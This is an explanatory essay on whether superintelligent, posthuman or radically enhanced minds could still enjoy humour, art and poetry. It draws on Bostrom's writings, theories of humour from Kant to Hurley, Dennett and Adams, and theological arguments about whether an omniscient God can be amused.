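# Could a superintelligent or radically enhanced mind still enjoy humour, art and poetry, and does the value of the future depend on it?

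## What exactly is the question?

Writers on the far future often imagine minds much more capable than any alive today, such as people who use technology to increase their memory and reasoning ability many times over, or machines that outthink everyone. Would such minds still enjoy humour, art and poetry? The question draws on the philosophy and psychology of humour and art, where people try to explain why we find anything funny or beautiful. It also belongs to ethics, since many people would count laughter and music among the things that make a life, or a whole future, worth having.

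Someone who has watched a great many sitcoms will often guess a punchline during the setup, and then doesn't find it funny. Philosophers and psychologists commonly explain humour by broken expectations, so on the face of it, a mind that predicted almost everything better than we do would have the same experience with every comedy.

But children also learn what to expect as they grow up, and we don't think of this as losing their sense of humour. A team at the University of Bristol surveyed the parents of 671 children under four and estimated that half of children appreciate some form of humour by the age of two months. In the first year this meant peekaboo, tickling, funny faces and the like. A smaller survey of 113 British parents, which the British Psychological Society summarised, found that the jokes children make themselves roughly progress from mainly peekaboo before the first birthday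 to chasing and funny body movements from one, jokes about objects, concepts and taboos from two, and jokes that play on the names of things from three. Parents are not neutral judges of their children's humour, and "appreciating" it at two months can only mean that a parent saw something like a smile. Still, children clearly give up some jokes and gain others as they grow. A baby with no words cannot find it funny to call a cat a dog, and few adults would spend an evening on peekaboo for their own entertainment. People dispute whether a much larger growth in intelligence would also bring new kinds of humour, or would leave a mind like the jaded sitcom viewer.

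### Which minds?

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people in nearly everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and Bostrom pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Under his definition, a superintelligence does not have to be a computer. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, likewise allows that it could be a biological being, such as a genetically engineered human.

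Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Social skills at that level presumably include being very good company. A mind could therefore meet the definition partly by writing better comedy than any human ever has, and we would still not know whether it enjoyed the comedy.

Radical enhancement starts from a person instead. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes it, contrasts it with moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to levels within or close to what humans can now reach. Radical enhancement takes them far past those levels. A review of his *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats some of his examples: running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years, and thinking a thousand times faster and more creatively than anyone now can. Agar is concerned with how far the result exceeds current human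 abilities, whether it comes from genes, upbringing or brain implants.

Asking whether a mind could *still* enjoy a joke fits a radically enhanced person better than a machine built from scratch. The person already has a sense of humour and may keep or lose it, but the machine might not start with one, so the question there is whether it would ever develop one.

The third term, posthuman, has had so many uses that Bostrom half wished to drop it. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy and active; cognition, which covers intellectual powers; and emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond to events and other people with fitting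 feelings. Since one is enough, a 400-year-old woman in perfect health, with ordinary intelligence and an ordinary sense of humour, would already be posthuman. The hard cases for humour and art are mostly those in which cognition has grown.

Bostrom's definition of cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, but also "special faculties" such as the capacity to understand and appreciate music, humour, narration and mathematics. If enhancement gave someone a vast memory but took away their ear for music, they would therefore have gained cognitive capacity in one respect and lost it in another, and the enhancement would to that extent have failed. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2003) had already treated musical appreciation and the sense of humour as faculties that could go higher than they do in us. In his *Letter from Utopia* (2007), an imagined posthuman urges present-day humans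 to amplify their minds, and lists music and humour first among the faculties to prize.

Bostrom's definition groups several faculties under cognition, but that doesn't mean they would improve together. The person with the vast memory and no ear for music would still be posthuman, because one capacity is enough. This doesn't undermine Bostrom's argument, since he claims only that *some* possible posthuman ways of being would be very good and says outright that others could be wretched. He also puts appreciating music under cognition and enjoying life under emotion, though he concedes that the two overlap. On this division, a mind might hear everything there is to hear in a fugue without feeling anything.

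### Bostrom's 170-year-old

Bostrom illustrates the idea with a story in the second person. At first, your capacities improve only within the normal human range. Your conversation becomes wittier, and your friends notice that you are more fun to be around. You begin to hear layers of structure in music that you had always missed, which gives you great joy. You still find gossip magazines amusing, "albeit in a different way than before", but you now get more out of Proust and the journal *Nature*. You watch less television and take up the saxophone in a jazz band.

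The story then moves to your 170th birthday. You have invented new art forms that use mental capacities you did not have before. You still listen to music, but it is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, the bland background music played in lifts and shops. You and your contemporaries speak a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts and feelings no unaugmented human could have. You also play a new kind of game that combines art in virtual reality, dance, humour, the interplay of personalities and some new faculties, and it is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years.

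None of this is evidence that things would go so well. Bostrom wrote the joy into each step of the story, and he offers it only to make it plausible that becoming posthuman could be good for us. He admits that soon after this point we can no longer imagine such a life. *Transhumanist Values* compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships. If the comparison is apt, people now are poorly placed to say what a posthuman would find funny, or to rule out that it would find something funny.

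Bostrom also does not say whether the 170-year-old ever listens to Mozart. She has music, but if the proportion holds, Mozart now sounds to her roughly as hotel lift music sounds to us, and she may no longer enjoy him.

A mind could stop enjoying *our* jokes and art and still have some of its own. Adults can outgrow peekaboo and come to enjoy satire. A posthuman might find every human comedy flat but still laugh with its friends at things no human could follow. The humour of a machine with no human past could be even further from ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a sense of humour would not survive if people handed complete power to AIs with very different goals, yet in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they allow that such an AI might have its own "distant analogue" of one. Someone who predicts that advanced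 minds will have no humour may mean that they will not laugh at what we laugh at, or may be making the much stronger claim that nothing will amuse them.

### Getting the joke and enjoying it

"Having a sense of humour" can mean recognising jokes, being amused by them or making them up, and a person can do one of these without another. A lawyer comparing two comedians' routines in a plagiarism case may recognise every joke and explain how it works without being amused. A gag writer on a bad day may write usable jokes and find none of them funny. Many people laugh easily but cannot make up a joke. The Bristol survey suggests that these abilities even develop at different ages. The team estimated that half of the children appreciated humour by two months and that half produced it by eleven months.

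Amusement is the pleasant state of finding something funny. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, describes it as a kind of pleasurable reaction that tends to lead to laughter if it is strong enough. But humour sometimes brings only a smile, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and laughter is a bodily process that depends partly on control of the breath. Most recent philosophers therefore treat amusement and laughter as separable. Shaw (2010), in *Philosophy of Humor*, objects that this consensus relies on a contested view of emotion, one that treats thought rather than bodily feeling as central. The dispute could matter a good deal for a mind without lungs. If amusement can exist without any tendency to laugh, lacking a body is no immediate obstacle to it.

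Amusement, on the other hand, involves pleasure on almost any account. John Morreall's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Humor*, sets out the philosopher Michael Clark's conditions for distinguishing amusement from recognition. A person must perceive or imagine something as incongruous, meaning that it doesn't fit the usual patterns. They must also enjoy doing so, and enjoy the incongruity at least partly for itself. The lawyer in the plagiarism case meets only the first condition. So does a comedy producer whose only delight in a script is that it will sell, since that delight has an ulterior reason. The claim that a very intelligent mind would "understand humour" may therefore say nothing about enjoyment. A mind could predict better than any human which audiences will laugh at which lines and still, like the lawyer, not enjoy the incongruity.

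The same distinctions apply to poems and music. A scholar can date a sonnet, scan its metre and identify every allusion without caring for it. A competent imitator can write passable Bach while bored. To appreciate a joke or a work of art, one has to understand it and also enjoy it or value it for its own sake. The definition includes valuing because a reader may value a bleak poem about a dead child but think it odd to say that they enjoyed it. Amusement is narrower, since it is a pleasure by definition. It also requires little understanding, as the two-month-olds show, if their parents interpret them correctly.

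### Could it, would it, and would it matter?

Whether a superintelligent or posthuman mind *could* enjoy humour, art and poetry is a question about possibility. Amusement may depend on some limitation, such as a failure to foresee, that a sufficiently capable mind would no longer have. If so, such a mind could not be amused, whatever anybody wanted. Theories of humour and aesthetic pleasure bear on the question, as does psychological research on people who differ in knowledge and ability.

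Whether such a mind *would* enjoy these things is a question about the minds that people actually create. The answer depends on how the mind came about, what its makers were aiming at, and what it would do if it could change its own tastes. A mind that could enjoy humour or art might still never do so. Most people could learn to love Chinese opera but never will. Similarly, a machine might be capable of having a sense of humour but lack one because nobody gave it one.

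Whether losing humour, art and poetry would matter is a question about value, which no discovery about minds can answer. Two people might agree that the rulers of the distant future will find nothing funny, yet disagree about whether this is a tragedy. It also depends on for whom the loss is supposed to matter. Bostrom distinguishes how well a life goes for the person living it from what that life adds to the world. A humourless mind might be missing something itself, or the future might be poorer for containing only such minds, and a person could believe either without the other. Bostrom also separates whether it is good to be posthuman from whether it would be good for one of us to become posthuman. Even if Joseph Haydn had a better life than some Joe Bloggs by Bloggs's own standards, it does not follow that Bloggs would benefit from turning into Haydn, since Bloggs might no longer exist.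 Bostrom thinks the case that someone would remain the same person is strongest when, among other things, the change is gradual and freely chosen, adds new capacities without sacrificing old ones, and leaves room to use the old ones occasionally, which could include enjoying the old jokes.

The question about value is difficult partly because jokes and songs are good for so many other things. Something has instrumental value if it leads to something else worth having, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Money is the usual example of instrumental value, and happiness of intrinsic value. Something can have both kinds of value.

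Agar's discussion of chess shows why the difference matters. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, held 700,000 games in memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with a brain chip of that capacity could compete with it on equal terms. Agar does not deny that such powers would be useful, but he thinks the player would lose something valuable in itself, the experience Kasparov had of developing a talent over many years. The reviewer is unconvinced and thinks there might still be room for human ingenuity in the game.

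People can likewise value humour for its own sake or for its usefulness. Morreall notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people often mention humour when asked what is important in their lives, and that couples put a sense of humour at or near the top of the traits they prize in each other. This shows how much they value it, but not in which way, because a funny spouse also helps in a quarrel. A mind with better means of making friends and easing tension would not need jokes for those purposes. If it lost anything by giving them up, it would be the enjoyment itself, or whatever else about a joke is worth having for its own sake.

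## What does finding something funny require of a mind?

Most people who hear the joke "A man walks into a bar. Ouch." first picture a pub, partly because so many jokes begin with somebody entering one. At "Ouch", they realise that the man has hit a metal bar. *The Hurley Model of Humor*, a course page from Bryn Mawr College, uses this joke to illustrate how much depends on the listener's assumptions. The same words are no longer funny if someone explains in advance that a metal bar is blocking the man's path.

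A joke needs a listener in the right state of mind, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that state is. If it includes being mistaken, feeling slightly threatened or competing with others, a mind far more capable than ours might rarely be in it.

### A clash with what we expect

Incongruity theory is now the dominant theory of humour, according to Morreall's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but its supporters don't all mean the same thing by incongruity. In 1790 Immanuel Kant wrote that we laugh when a "strained expectation" suddenly turns into nothing. One of his examples is a merchant who had to throw all his goods overboard in a storm and grieved so much that his wig turned grey that night. In the bar joke, we expect a story about a man in a pub and there is no story. Kant thought that we learn nothing from this and that it doesn't satisfy our understanding.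 He believed the pleasure is bodily, because the sudden shift of thought jostles the intestines and diaphragm and we enjoy the jostling.

Arthur Schopenhauer thought the clash was between a concept and the thing we apply it to. He tells of prison guards who let a convict play cards with them, caught him cheating and threw him out. They applied the rule that bad company should be thrown out, and forgot that he was a prisoner. The bar joke fits this account more loosely because it depends on wording, but "walks into a bar" does cover both a visit to a pub and a collision, and "Ouch" makes us notice how little the two have in common. Schopenhauer thought we enjoy the clash because seeing is effortless and reasoning is hard work, so we like to catch out that "strict, untiring, troublesome governess, the reason".

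Morreall counts anything that breaks our usual patterns as incongruous. He points out that when we hear a joke a second time, we in a sense expect the punchline, but it still violates our *ordinary* expectations.

These versions have different consequences for a mind that makes fewer mistakes. If Kant is right, a mind that rarely expected the wrong thing would rarely laugh, and a mind without a diaphragm would get no pleasure from a joke. Schopenhauer's clash doesn't require anyone to be fooled. A concept is useful because it groups different things together, as "dog" groups a Chihuahua with a St Bernard, so even a very intelligent mind would keep meeting things that fit its concepts oddly. But if it reasoned without effort, it might take little delight in seeing reason fail. On Morreall's version, a mind could know exactly how a joke would end, and so not be surprised, but still notice that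 the ending breaks the usual pattern.

### Why a clash is not enough

Coming home to find your house burned down clashes with what you expected, but it is unlikely to amuse you. Greengross and Mankoff (2012), in *Inside "Inside Jokes"*, use this example against incongruity theories in general. James Beattie, the first philosopher to analyse humour in terms of incongruity, noticed the problem in 1779 and replied that fear, pity or disgust can suppress the urge to laugh. Michael Clark's requirement that we enjoy the incongruity for itself also excludes the burned house, but it doesn't distinguish amusement from other kinds of enjoyment. The audience at *Oedipus the King* hears Oedipus vow to punish the old king's killer, knows that he is the killer, and may enjoy the irony without finding it funny.

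The psychologists Thomas Shultz and Jerry Suls argued that we enjoy resolving an incongruity, rather than the incongruity itself. In the joke "A man walks into a bar. Ouch," the "ouch" makes no sense if the bar is a pub, so we reinterpret "bar" as a metal rod, and the word fits. "A man walks into a bar. Thursday" has an incongruity but no resolution, and Shultz would call it nonsense. He thought that children demand a resolution after about the age of seven.

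There is some experimental evidence that people go through these steps. *From incoherence to mirth* reports four experiments on "garden-path" jokes, which lead the reader towards one interpretation and then force a switch to another. Readers found the joke endings less predictable and harder to grasp than ordinary endings to the same texts, and they spent longer on the final word. Their brain responses also showed slight difficulty in fitting the word's meaning to what came before. This supports the idea that people revise a first interpretation, but it doesn't show that they need the difficulty to enjoy the joke. If they do, a quicker mind would resolve "bar" too easily to enjoy it much and would need a harder puzzle. Some humour, such as Greengross and Mankoff's example of slapstick, seems to contain no puzzle.

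Morreall adds that amusement is a form of play. Someone who heard "Ouch" from the next room and took it seriously would go and help, but someone who hears it in a joke can enjoy the oddness because there is nothing to do. He imagines spilling ketchup on his shirt at a dinner party so that it looks like a bullet hole. He could laugh at that, but if he had spilled sulphuric acid, he should be frightened. Some of the evidence comes from chimpanzees and gorillas, which relax their mouths and pant when they chase, wrestle and tickle each other. Many researchers think that human laughter evolved from this signal that an attack isn't real. That would explain why, on one estimate, we are thirty times more likely to laugh in company than alone.

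The philosopher George Santayana would have expected very rational minds to be humourless. He wrote that man, as a rational animal, can like absurdity no better than he can like hunger or cold. Morreall answers that joking exercises our powers of thought in unusual and extreme ways, much as sport exercises the body. He adds that a person who laughs at his own mishap sees it as he would see somebody else's, which is more objective than being angry about it. If so, greater rationality would not prevent a mind from finding things funny. A mind that felt less threatened would also have more occasions to play. It might need play less, since the biologist Marek Špinka suggests that young animals play partly to learn to cope with unexpected situations. But people still play tennis even though they no longer need to run from predators. A mind with no companions might have reason to stop laughing,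 since it would have nobody to signal to, but this seems a weaker reason for it to stop being amused.

### Violations that do no harm

In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) propose three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for humour. A person must see a situation as a violation, something that threatens their sense of how the world ought to be. They must also see it as benign, and they must see it in both ways at once. In the bar joke a man gets hurt, but he is imaginary and presumably has only a bump on the head. They say a violation can seem benign if another norm permits it, if the person doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or if the event is remote or hypothetical.

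They tested the idea on immoral behaviour, which psychologists had mostly associated with disgust and other negative feelings. In the first experiment, 66 people on a university campus read four pairs of stories. In one pair, a dying man tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his ashes, and the son either buries them or snorts them. On average, 44 per cent of participants said the stories with a violation made them laugh, compared with 5 per cent for the ordinary versions. In the second experiment, a research assistant watched 73 people read one version of the story about the ashes. Of those who could see the son's behaviour as both wrong and not wrong, 44 per cent smiled or laughed, compared with 13 per cent of the rest.

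Two further experiments varied how benign the violation was. In one, thirty-six students read about a man who uses his kitten for sexual pleasure. The version in which the kitten purred amused 61 per cent of its readers, and the version in which it whined amused 28 per cent. In the other, students read about a church that raffles off a large car to its members. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers were about equally likely to be disgusted, but the story amused 92 per cent of the non-churchgoers and only 62 per cent of the churchgoers.

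These studies used small samples of people on campuses, and the kitten study had only 36 students, so a few different answers would have made its result much weaker. The studies do suggest that people often laugh at violations that seem harmless, but they are far weaker evidence that *all* humour needs a violation. A clever pun breaks at most a rule about speaking clearly, and it's hard to see how that threatens anybody's sense of how the world ought to be.

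If the theory is correct, a mind that felt less threatened could well be amused more often than we are, because more violations would seem benign to it. The non-churchgoers had less at stake and found the raffle funnier. But a mind that cared about nothing would not see any violations. In *You Must Be Joking!* (2019), the psychologists Leo Kant and Elisabeth Norman describe a "sweet spot" in which an event is both a violation and benign, and psychological distance helps to determine whether it falls there. The mind would have to be safe and still have views about how things ought to go. It needn't be in danger, since the man who hits the bar is somebody else. Nor does it need to make mistakes, because people can see a violation coming and still regard it as one.

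### Triumph and relief

Thomas Hobbes traced laughter to "sudden glory", the feeling of being better than someone else or than we used to be. On this theory, we laugh at the man because we would have seen the bar, or at ourselves because a second ago we were picturing a pub.

A superintelligence without rivals would hardly discover its superiority *suddenly*. Hobbes thought that people who see few abilities in themselves are the most prone to this sort of laughter, and that great minds should compare themselves only with the most able. Such a mind might at best laugh at its own earlier versions, provided it kept improving.

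But superiority doesn't seem necessary for humour. In an experiment by Lambert Deckers (1993), people lifted a series of weights that looked identical. After several that weighed the same, they picked up one that was much heavier or lighter, and most of them laughed, though there was nobody to feel superior to. Superiority isn't sufficient either. Francis Hutcheson pointed out in 1750 that a gentleman in a coach who sees ragged beggars knows he is better off, but is more likely to weep than laugh. *Play-mirth theory*, a more recent paper, adds puns, self-deprecating jokes and laughing *with* other people to the cases that superiority explains badly. So a lack of rivals would remove some kinds of laughter, such as gloating, but leave much of the rest.

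Herbert Spencer and Sigmund Freud thought that laughter releases nervous energy we have summoned but don't need. A listener prepares to follow a long story about a pub, or briefly pities the man, and then "Ouch" makes the effort unnecessary. On this theory, a mind that never prepared more than it needed would have nothing to release. But almost no philosopher or psychologist now explains humour this way. Freud also held that dirty and aggressive jokes save us the energy we usually spend on repressing such feelings, so the people who repress them most ought to laugh hardest. But Hans Eysenck's studies found that people who express such feelings enjoy these jokes most. The theory therefore gives us little reason to expect a calm and efficient mind to be humourless.

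### Mirth as a reward for catching mistakes

Most of these theories explain what we laugh at. Matthew Hurley wanted to know why amusement exists at all, and he made that the subject of his undergraduate thesis at Tufts University, according to Tufts Now's *Everyone's a Comedian*. With the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Reginald Adams, he turned the thesis into the book *Inside Jokes* (2011). The book makes error central to humour, which should worry anyone who hopes that a nearly infallible mind would find things funny.

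Hurley, Dennett and Adams begin with the fact that people have to think quickly. Someone who hears a rustle in the grass cannot list every possible cause before deciding whether to run. So we make what Hurley calls "quick and dirty guesses" about what is going on and what will happen next. Most are good enough, but if we don't notice that one is wrong, it can mislead our later thinking, and we may store it in long-term memory as a fact.

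We would do well to check our guesses, but checking uses limited attention and memory that we need for the next thought, and the benefit usually comes later. Hurley, Dennett and Adams also believe that emotions drive all our thinking, so a brain does no demanding work without some incentive. They argue that evolution got us to hunt for our own mistakes by making it fun to find them, just as it got our ancestors to seek out sugar by making it taste sweet. They call the pleasure of finding a mistake mirth.

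The theory has five conditions, which Greengross and Mankoff set out in their review. They concern a "mental space", the part of working memory in which we put together our current picture of a situation and keep revising it. In the bar joke they work as follows:

1. The listener's picture contains an active belief, namely that the man has gone into a pub.
2. The belief got there covertly. The joke never mentions a pub, and the listener never decided to picture one.
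3. The listener is committed to the belief, at least within the story, and isn't merely entertaining it as a possibility.
4. "Ouch" doesn't fit. The listener compares the two readings, and the pub turns out to be false.
5. The discovery doesn't bring any strong negative emotion.

If any of these conditions is missing, the listener should feel no mirth. A listener who already knows about the metal bar has no false belief to discover. A listener who immediately wonders which kind of bar it is hasn't committed to either meaning. The fifth condition fails if the story is true and the man is the listener's father, who has lost an eye.

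The requirement that the belief be active is harder to apply. The book describes a woman who means to stop at a cash machine on her way to a shop and forgets. In one version, a friend asks her where the nearest machine is, and she remembers. In the other, she wonders whether she can afford something, looks for the receipt from the machine to check her balance, and realises that she never went. According to the book, only the second is funny, because her search relied on the false belief. Greengross and Mankoff can't see why the first version wouldn't involve a similar belief, and aren't sure that the second is funny. Such disagreement about an everyday example makes it difficult to use these conditions to predict what would amuse a superintelligence.

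According to Hurley, Dennett and Adams, jokes exploit a reward that originally served another purpose. A comedian plants false beliefs in us so that we can have the pleasure of removing them. Dennett compares humour to chocolate cake, which gives us more sweetness than anything in nature. An instinct in herring gull chicks can be exploited in a similar way. The chicks peck at a red spot on a parent's beak to get food, but the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked harder at a suitably coloured knitting needle than at an accurate model of a gull's head.

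We also laugh at other people's false beliefs. A woman phones her elderly husband, Herman, to warn him that a madman is driving the wrong way on Route 280. "Not just one," he says, "there are hundreds!" Herman is the one driving the wrong way, and we enjoy his mistake because we can work out what he believes. A mind that rarely made mistakes could still find them in others, and would find many if it lived among humans. It is less clear whether it would have come to enjoy finding them, since on this theory the reward evolved for keeping one's own beliefs in order.

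So a mind that made fewer mistakes would feel mirth at them less often, and "bar" would probably not fool it. If it also had less to fear, more of the mistakes it still made would be harmless enough to be funny. Having no rivals would matter less. According to a review of the book in *Science*, excerpted in *why we laugh* (Bownds, 2011), laughter is supposed to signal publicly how well we clean up our minds, and it attracts friends and sexual partners. A mind with nobody to attract could do without laughter and still have a use for mirth.

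### Learning what not to think

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had connected humour with errors three decades earlier, in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980). He argued that common-sense reasoning is unreliable and that nobody can repair it. A child may reason that ten is almost eleven, eleven is almost twelve, and so on, and conclude that ten is almost a hundred. Each step looks fine, and reasoning about nearness is too useful to give up altogether, so she has to learn not to repeat this kind of step too many times. Minsky thought that we each collect a vast number of such exceptions, perhaps millions, as unconscious "censors" that stop us from repeating lines of thought that have failed before.

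In his view, humour helps the censors learn. The mind interprets a situation through a "frame", a stored description of a typical case that fills in whatever we haven't seen. If we see someone in a sitting posture, we assume there is a chair. In the joke "A man walks into a bar. Ouch", the first sentence brings up the frame for a pub, and the second makes us replace it. Laughter then interrupts our reasoning so that we don't follow the mistake any further, and keeps our attention on the mistake while a censor learns to recognise it.

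Hurley, Dennett and Adams think that mirth rewards us for finding a particular false belief, whereas Minsky thinks that laughter helps us avoid the same *kind* of mistake in future. This would explain why old jokes fade, because the censor now recognises the situation before the punchline. It also suggests that a fast learner would use up jokes quickly. Minsky noticed that people don't tire of jokes about forbidden aspects of sex, and suggested that the censors for sex learn slowly. That may be true, but he offers little independent evidence for it, and without that assumption the persistence of sexual jokes would count against his theory.

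A fast learner might keep finding new mistakes to laugh at, however. In *Humor and Censorship*, a section of his later book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky points out that our most productive ways of thinking are also the ones most liable to go wrong. We could make fewer errors by sticking to cautious logic, but we would discover less. Metaphors and analogies give us new ideas, and many of them are bad. A superintelligence that wanted to discover things might have to put up with a steady supply of bad analogies. (The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber would later tie jokes to learning as well.)

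Minsky was less sure why any of this should be pleasant. He remarked in a note that nobody had a sophisticated theory of pleasure, and that the usual explanations of why we enjoy humour therefore seem "built on sand". *Inside Jokes* proposes that the pleasure is a reward for work the brain would otherwise neglect.

### Is the error theory right?

The philosopher Whitley Kaufman (2013), in *Does Evolution Have A Sense of Humor?*, thinks that the theory in *Inside Jokes* is almost certainly wrong. He objects that it is hard to refute. *Inside Jokes* allows that culture may have put humour to other uses, so its defenders can say that any joke that doesn't fit the theory no longer serves humour's original function, and nobody can go back and observe the original humour to check. He also finds the theory too intellectual to explain slapstick or the two most popular kinds of joke, dirty and ethnic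 ones. Kaufman himself thinks humour gives us a sense of comic relief when we confront the incongruities of human nature.

The complaint about refutation seems strongest against the evolutionary story. The five conditions concern what happens in a listener's mind now, and Hurley says that psychologists can test these "cognitive-mechanical details". Dirty jokes are also less of a problem for the theory than Kaufman suggests. In one of the book's examples, a man with bronchitis whispers, "Is the doctor at home?" The doctor's young wife whispers back, "No. Come right in." We had assumed that he came for treatment, which is the sort of covert assumption the theory requires. According to the book, sex, violence and stereotypes magnify mirth but aren't its source. This may well be right, but most of the fun in this joke comes from the sex, and five conditions about false beliefs don't explain why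 an equally misleading story about a plumber would be less funny.

Slapstick might fit the theory that humour comes from correcting a false belief, if we count the victim's mistake. A man in a silent film strides towards a metal bar because he believes the way is clear, and the audience can see that it isn't. But with enough ingenuity, one can find a false belief in almost anything. Greengross and Mankoff complain that the theory's proponents judge for themselves whether it fits, just as incongruity theorists always manage to find an incongruity. They want rules clear enough for independent judges to agree on which jokes contain a covert false belief. People also laugh at episodes of *Seinfeld* they have seen many times, when there seems to be no false belief left to correct.

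Similar doubts apply to the rival theories. In *The Frog Test*, Amir (2016) observes that supporters of different accounts all tend to be very confident, which suggests that introspection is a poor way to choose between them. In a review on the book's own website, under *Advance Praise for Inside Jokes*, the philosopher Tim Lewens says that Hurley, Dennett and Adams regard their theory as a "provisional staging post", which he thinks is probably the right attitude. Their theory probably describes one common way of being amused, but it is less likely to describe every way.

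### Could a mind ever stop assuming things?

If they are right about all humour, a mind would stop finding amusement in its own mistakes only if it stopped taking things for granted. In one passage of *Humour and Paradox Laid Bare*, Peter Cave (2005) concludes that an all-seeing god would see no joke. But a superintelligence isn't all-seeing, because it has finite memory and computing power and has to act before it has considered everything.

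More speed helps less than one might think. If a situation leaves twenty points open, each with two possible readings, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Fifty open points give about 10^15. Since 2^30 is roughly a billion, a mind a billion times faster than ours could check every combination for only about thirty more open points than we can. No sensible reasoner checks them all. Sometimes it can prove that a whole class of possibilities doesn't matter, but mostly it has to set possibilities aside without looking at them, which is largely what making an assumption is.

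A careful mind could still avoid committing itself. It might give the pub a probability of 97 per cent and the metal bar 3 per cent, then adjust those numbers on hearing "Ouch". The third condition would not be met, so the mind would not find the joke funny. This is easy with "bar", but a mind can only give a probability to an assumption it has thought of, and it can't have thought of everything. A person listening to the joke also assumes that the man is awake, walking forwards and bigger than the bar, and has probably considered none of this. A larger mind could list far more of its assumptions than we can, but if it was finite and had limited time, it would still miss some.

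Such a mind would therefore still adopt false beliefs without noticing, and would sometimes catch them. It might not enjoy this, since a spell-checker also finds mistakes, presumably without enjoyment. Dennett says that the checking only gets done "if it's fun", but he is talking about brains that evolved to do what feels good. An engineer might build a mind that checked its beliefs on a fixed schedule, with no reward for finding an error. A person with a radically enhanced memory, however, already has that reward. Unless the enhancement removed it, she would still enjoy jokes, though they would need to be better ones.

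## Can something please us when we know what is coming?

Even a very capable finite mind will make assumptions and sometimes discover that one is false, but it may rarely do so while listening to a joke or a song. Like the jaded sitcom viewer, it might usually see the ending coming. Whether it could still enjoy jokes and songs depends on how much of the pleasure comes from not knowing what comes next.

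Philosophers of religion have discussed the most extreme case, a God who knows everything. Their arguments are useful even to people who don't believe in God, because if a being that foresees every punchline could still be amused, foresight alone wouldn't stop a superintelligence from being amused either.

### Could an all-knowing being be amused?

In *Taking Laughter Seriously* (1983), John Morreall argued that the Christian God could have no sense of humour. The philosopher Rik Peels, in *Does God Have a Sense of Humour?*, a lecture handout, quotes the argument, which runs roughly like this:

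1. To be amused, a mind must go through a psychological shift, such as discovering something or coming to see it in a new way.
2. God knows every past, present and future event, so nothing can surprise him and he has nothing to discover.
3. God cannot adopt a new way of looking at anything.
4. God is changeless, so he cannot go through a shift of any kind.
5. Therefore nothing can amuse God.

If amusement is a mental shift, a changeless God cannot be amused, whatever he knows. Omniscience could make a difference only to a being that can change, and such a being might shift without learning anything. In a passage that the philosopher Kramer quotes, Morreall describes the shift behind laughter as a move out of a serious state of mind. For example, someone who knows a colleague's speech by heart can listen to it solemnly for ten minutes and then start to see it as absurd, without learning anything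 new about it.

The poet Charles Baudelaire had already connected laughter with ignorance in his 1855 essay *De l'essence du rire et généralement du comique dans les arts plastiques*. He wrote that Christ knew anger and tears but never laughed, and concluded that nothing is comic to a being with absolute knowledge and power. If so, laughter always involves some ignorance and weakness.

Baudelaire's reason was different from Morreall's. His essay *On the Essence of Laughter* traces laughter to the idea of our own superiority. When we laugh at a man who slips on the ice, we are unconsciously proud that we would have kept our footing. He thought we laugh because we are infinitely great compared with the animals and infinitely wretched compared with an absolute being.

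On Baudelaire's account, minds that are better than ours but not perfect might find more to laugh at than we do. He expected nations to find more occasions for comedy as they advanced, until they reached some final purification. His example of a being far above ordinary people is Melmoth, the hero of a Gothic novel, who is so strong and intelligent that some of the laws of human life no longer apply to him. Melmoth laughs constantly, out of rage and suffering, as he compares himself with the "caterpillars of humanity". We have already seen that feeling superior is a poor explanation of many kinds of humour, so this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. But Baudelaire's essay shows that a perfect mind could lack humour even if humour didn't decline steadily as minds improved.

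### Replies to the argument

In *Smiling with God* (1987), Robert Roberts objects to Morreall's first premise. He argues that Morreall confuses a psychological shift with surprise, and that humour doesn't require even a shift. Most people who know the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit can switch between the two at will, which is a shift without surprise. And a friend's ridiculous hat may amuse you all afternoon, long after you have stopped seeing anything new in it. Roberts adds that humour requires being serious about something, and that what people find funny depends partly on what they take seriously. A mind could presumably know everything and still be serious about some of it.

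In *Omniscience and humor*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2011) discusses a simpler argument that an omniscient being finds nothing funny, because finding something funny always involves surprise and an omniscient being is never surprised. He doubts both premises. Some people, including Pruss by his own account, tell jokes badly because they start laughing as they approach the punchline. They clearly find the joke funny, although they may have told it many times. Pruss suggests that humour may require only that something thwart an expectation that would be reasonable at first sight, which can happen without anyone being surprised. He also wonders whether a being could be *eternally* surprised, much as a person might never get over the beauty of the world. He admits that he may not be able to reject both premises, because if eternal surprise is possible, perhaps the laughing joke-teller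 is always surprised, but rejecting either one is enough to defeat the argument.

The joke-teller is a good counterexample to the claim that we must be surprised every time. He is a weaker counterexample to the claim that we must have been surprised once, because the punchline presumably surprised him when he first heard the joke, and he may now be enjoying the memory or looking forward to his friends' reaction. A radically enhanced person would also have many first hearings to remember, but an omniscient God would have none.

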